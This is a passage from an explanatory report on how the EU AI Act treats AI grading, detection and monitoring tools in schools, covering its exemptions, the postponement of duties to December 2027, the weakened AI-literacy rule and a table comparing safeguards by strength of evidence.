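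In its examples, the European Commission counts an AI grader as high-risk if its marks contribute to a final evaluation. It also counts a learning assistant that gives feedback as high-risk if the teacher uses its reports to decide grades, but not a pronunciation tool that only the student uses.

Some of the exemptions are harder to defend. Software that checks homework for plagiarism is not high-risk in these examples, because students write homework without supervision and the software doesn't monitor them during a test. By the same reasoning, the AI detector that checked Dana's essay would probably be exempt, although a false accusation can do as much damage after homework as after an exam. The Commission also exempts a system that examines a student's behaviour in an online test after a human supervisor has become suspicious. The idea is that the system only adds to a person's judgement,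 but a supervisor whose suspicion is wrong may become much surer of it if the software also flags the student. The examples don't mention dropout scores like Dana's.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The July 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational uses, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists education among the fields affected. The delay does not cover the ban on emotion inference.

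A company that has lawfully sold a system before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act did limit this exemption to August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which should include many of those in state schools. Even so, companies have a reason to launch products before the deadline and then change them as little as possible.

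The July regulation also weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A school could probably comply with a short training session. In the Greek experiment, the teachers who deferred most to the AI were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, which gives little reason to think that such confidence will make teachers better at catching errors.

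### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Concern it protects | Concern it can harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher checks AI output | Group fairness, trust | Social privacy | Moderate: a large experiment found that many errors survive, and a classroom trial found better revisions with AI-assisted feedback |
| Leaving out student descriptions | Group fairness, privacy | Quality of help for students with particular needs | Strong that labels affect comments, weak on the effects for students |
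| Bias audits | Group fairness | Privacy | Strong for finding bias in models, weak for reducing it in schools |
| Consent and opt-out | Autonomy (choice), privacy | Fairness, if refusing costs help or skews the data | Weak: mostly surveys and interviews |
| AI literacy lessons | Calibrated reliance | Use of correct AI answers | Weak and mixed: short experiments |
| Co-written classroom rules | Trust, procedural fairness | Privacy and choice of students who need exceptions | Very weak: apparently no trials |
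| School bans | Autonomy (learning without AI), privacy | Autonomy (choice), fairness for students with little help at home | Weak: indirect evidence from learning experiments |
| EU ban on emotion inference | Privacy | Choice of students who would welcome such tools | Weak: students dislike sensing, but the ban's effects are unknown |
| EU high-risk duties | Group and procedural fairness | Privacy, where bias checks need sensitive data | None yet: the duties start in December 2027 |
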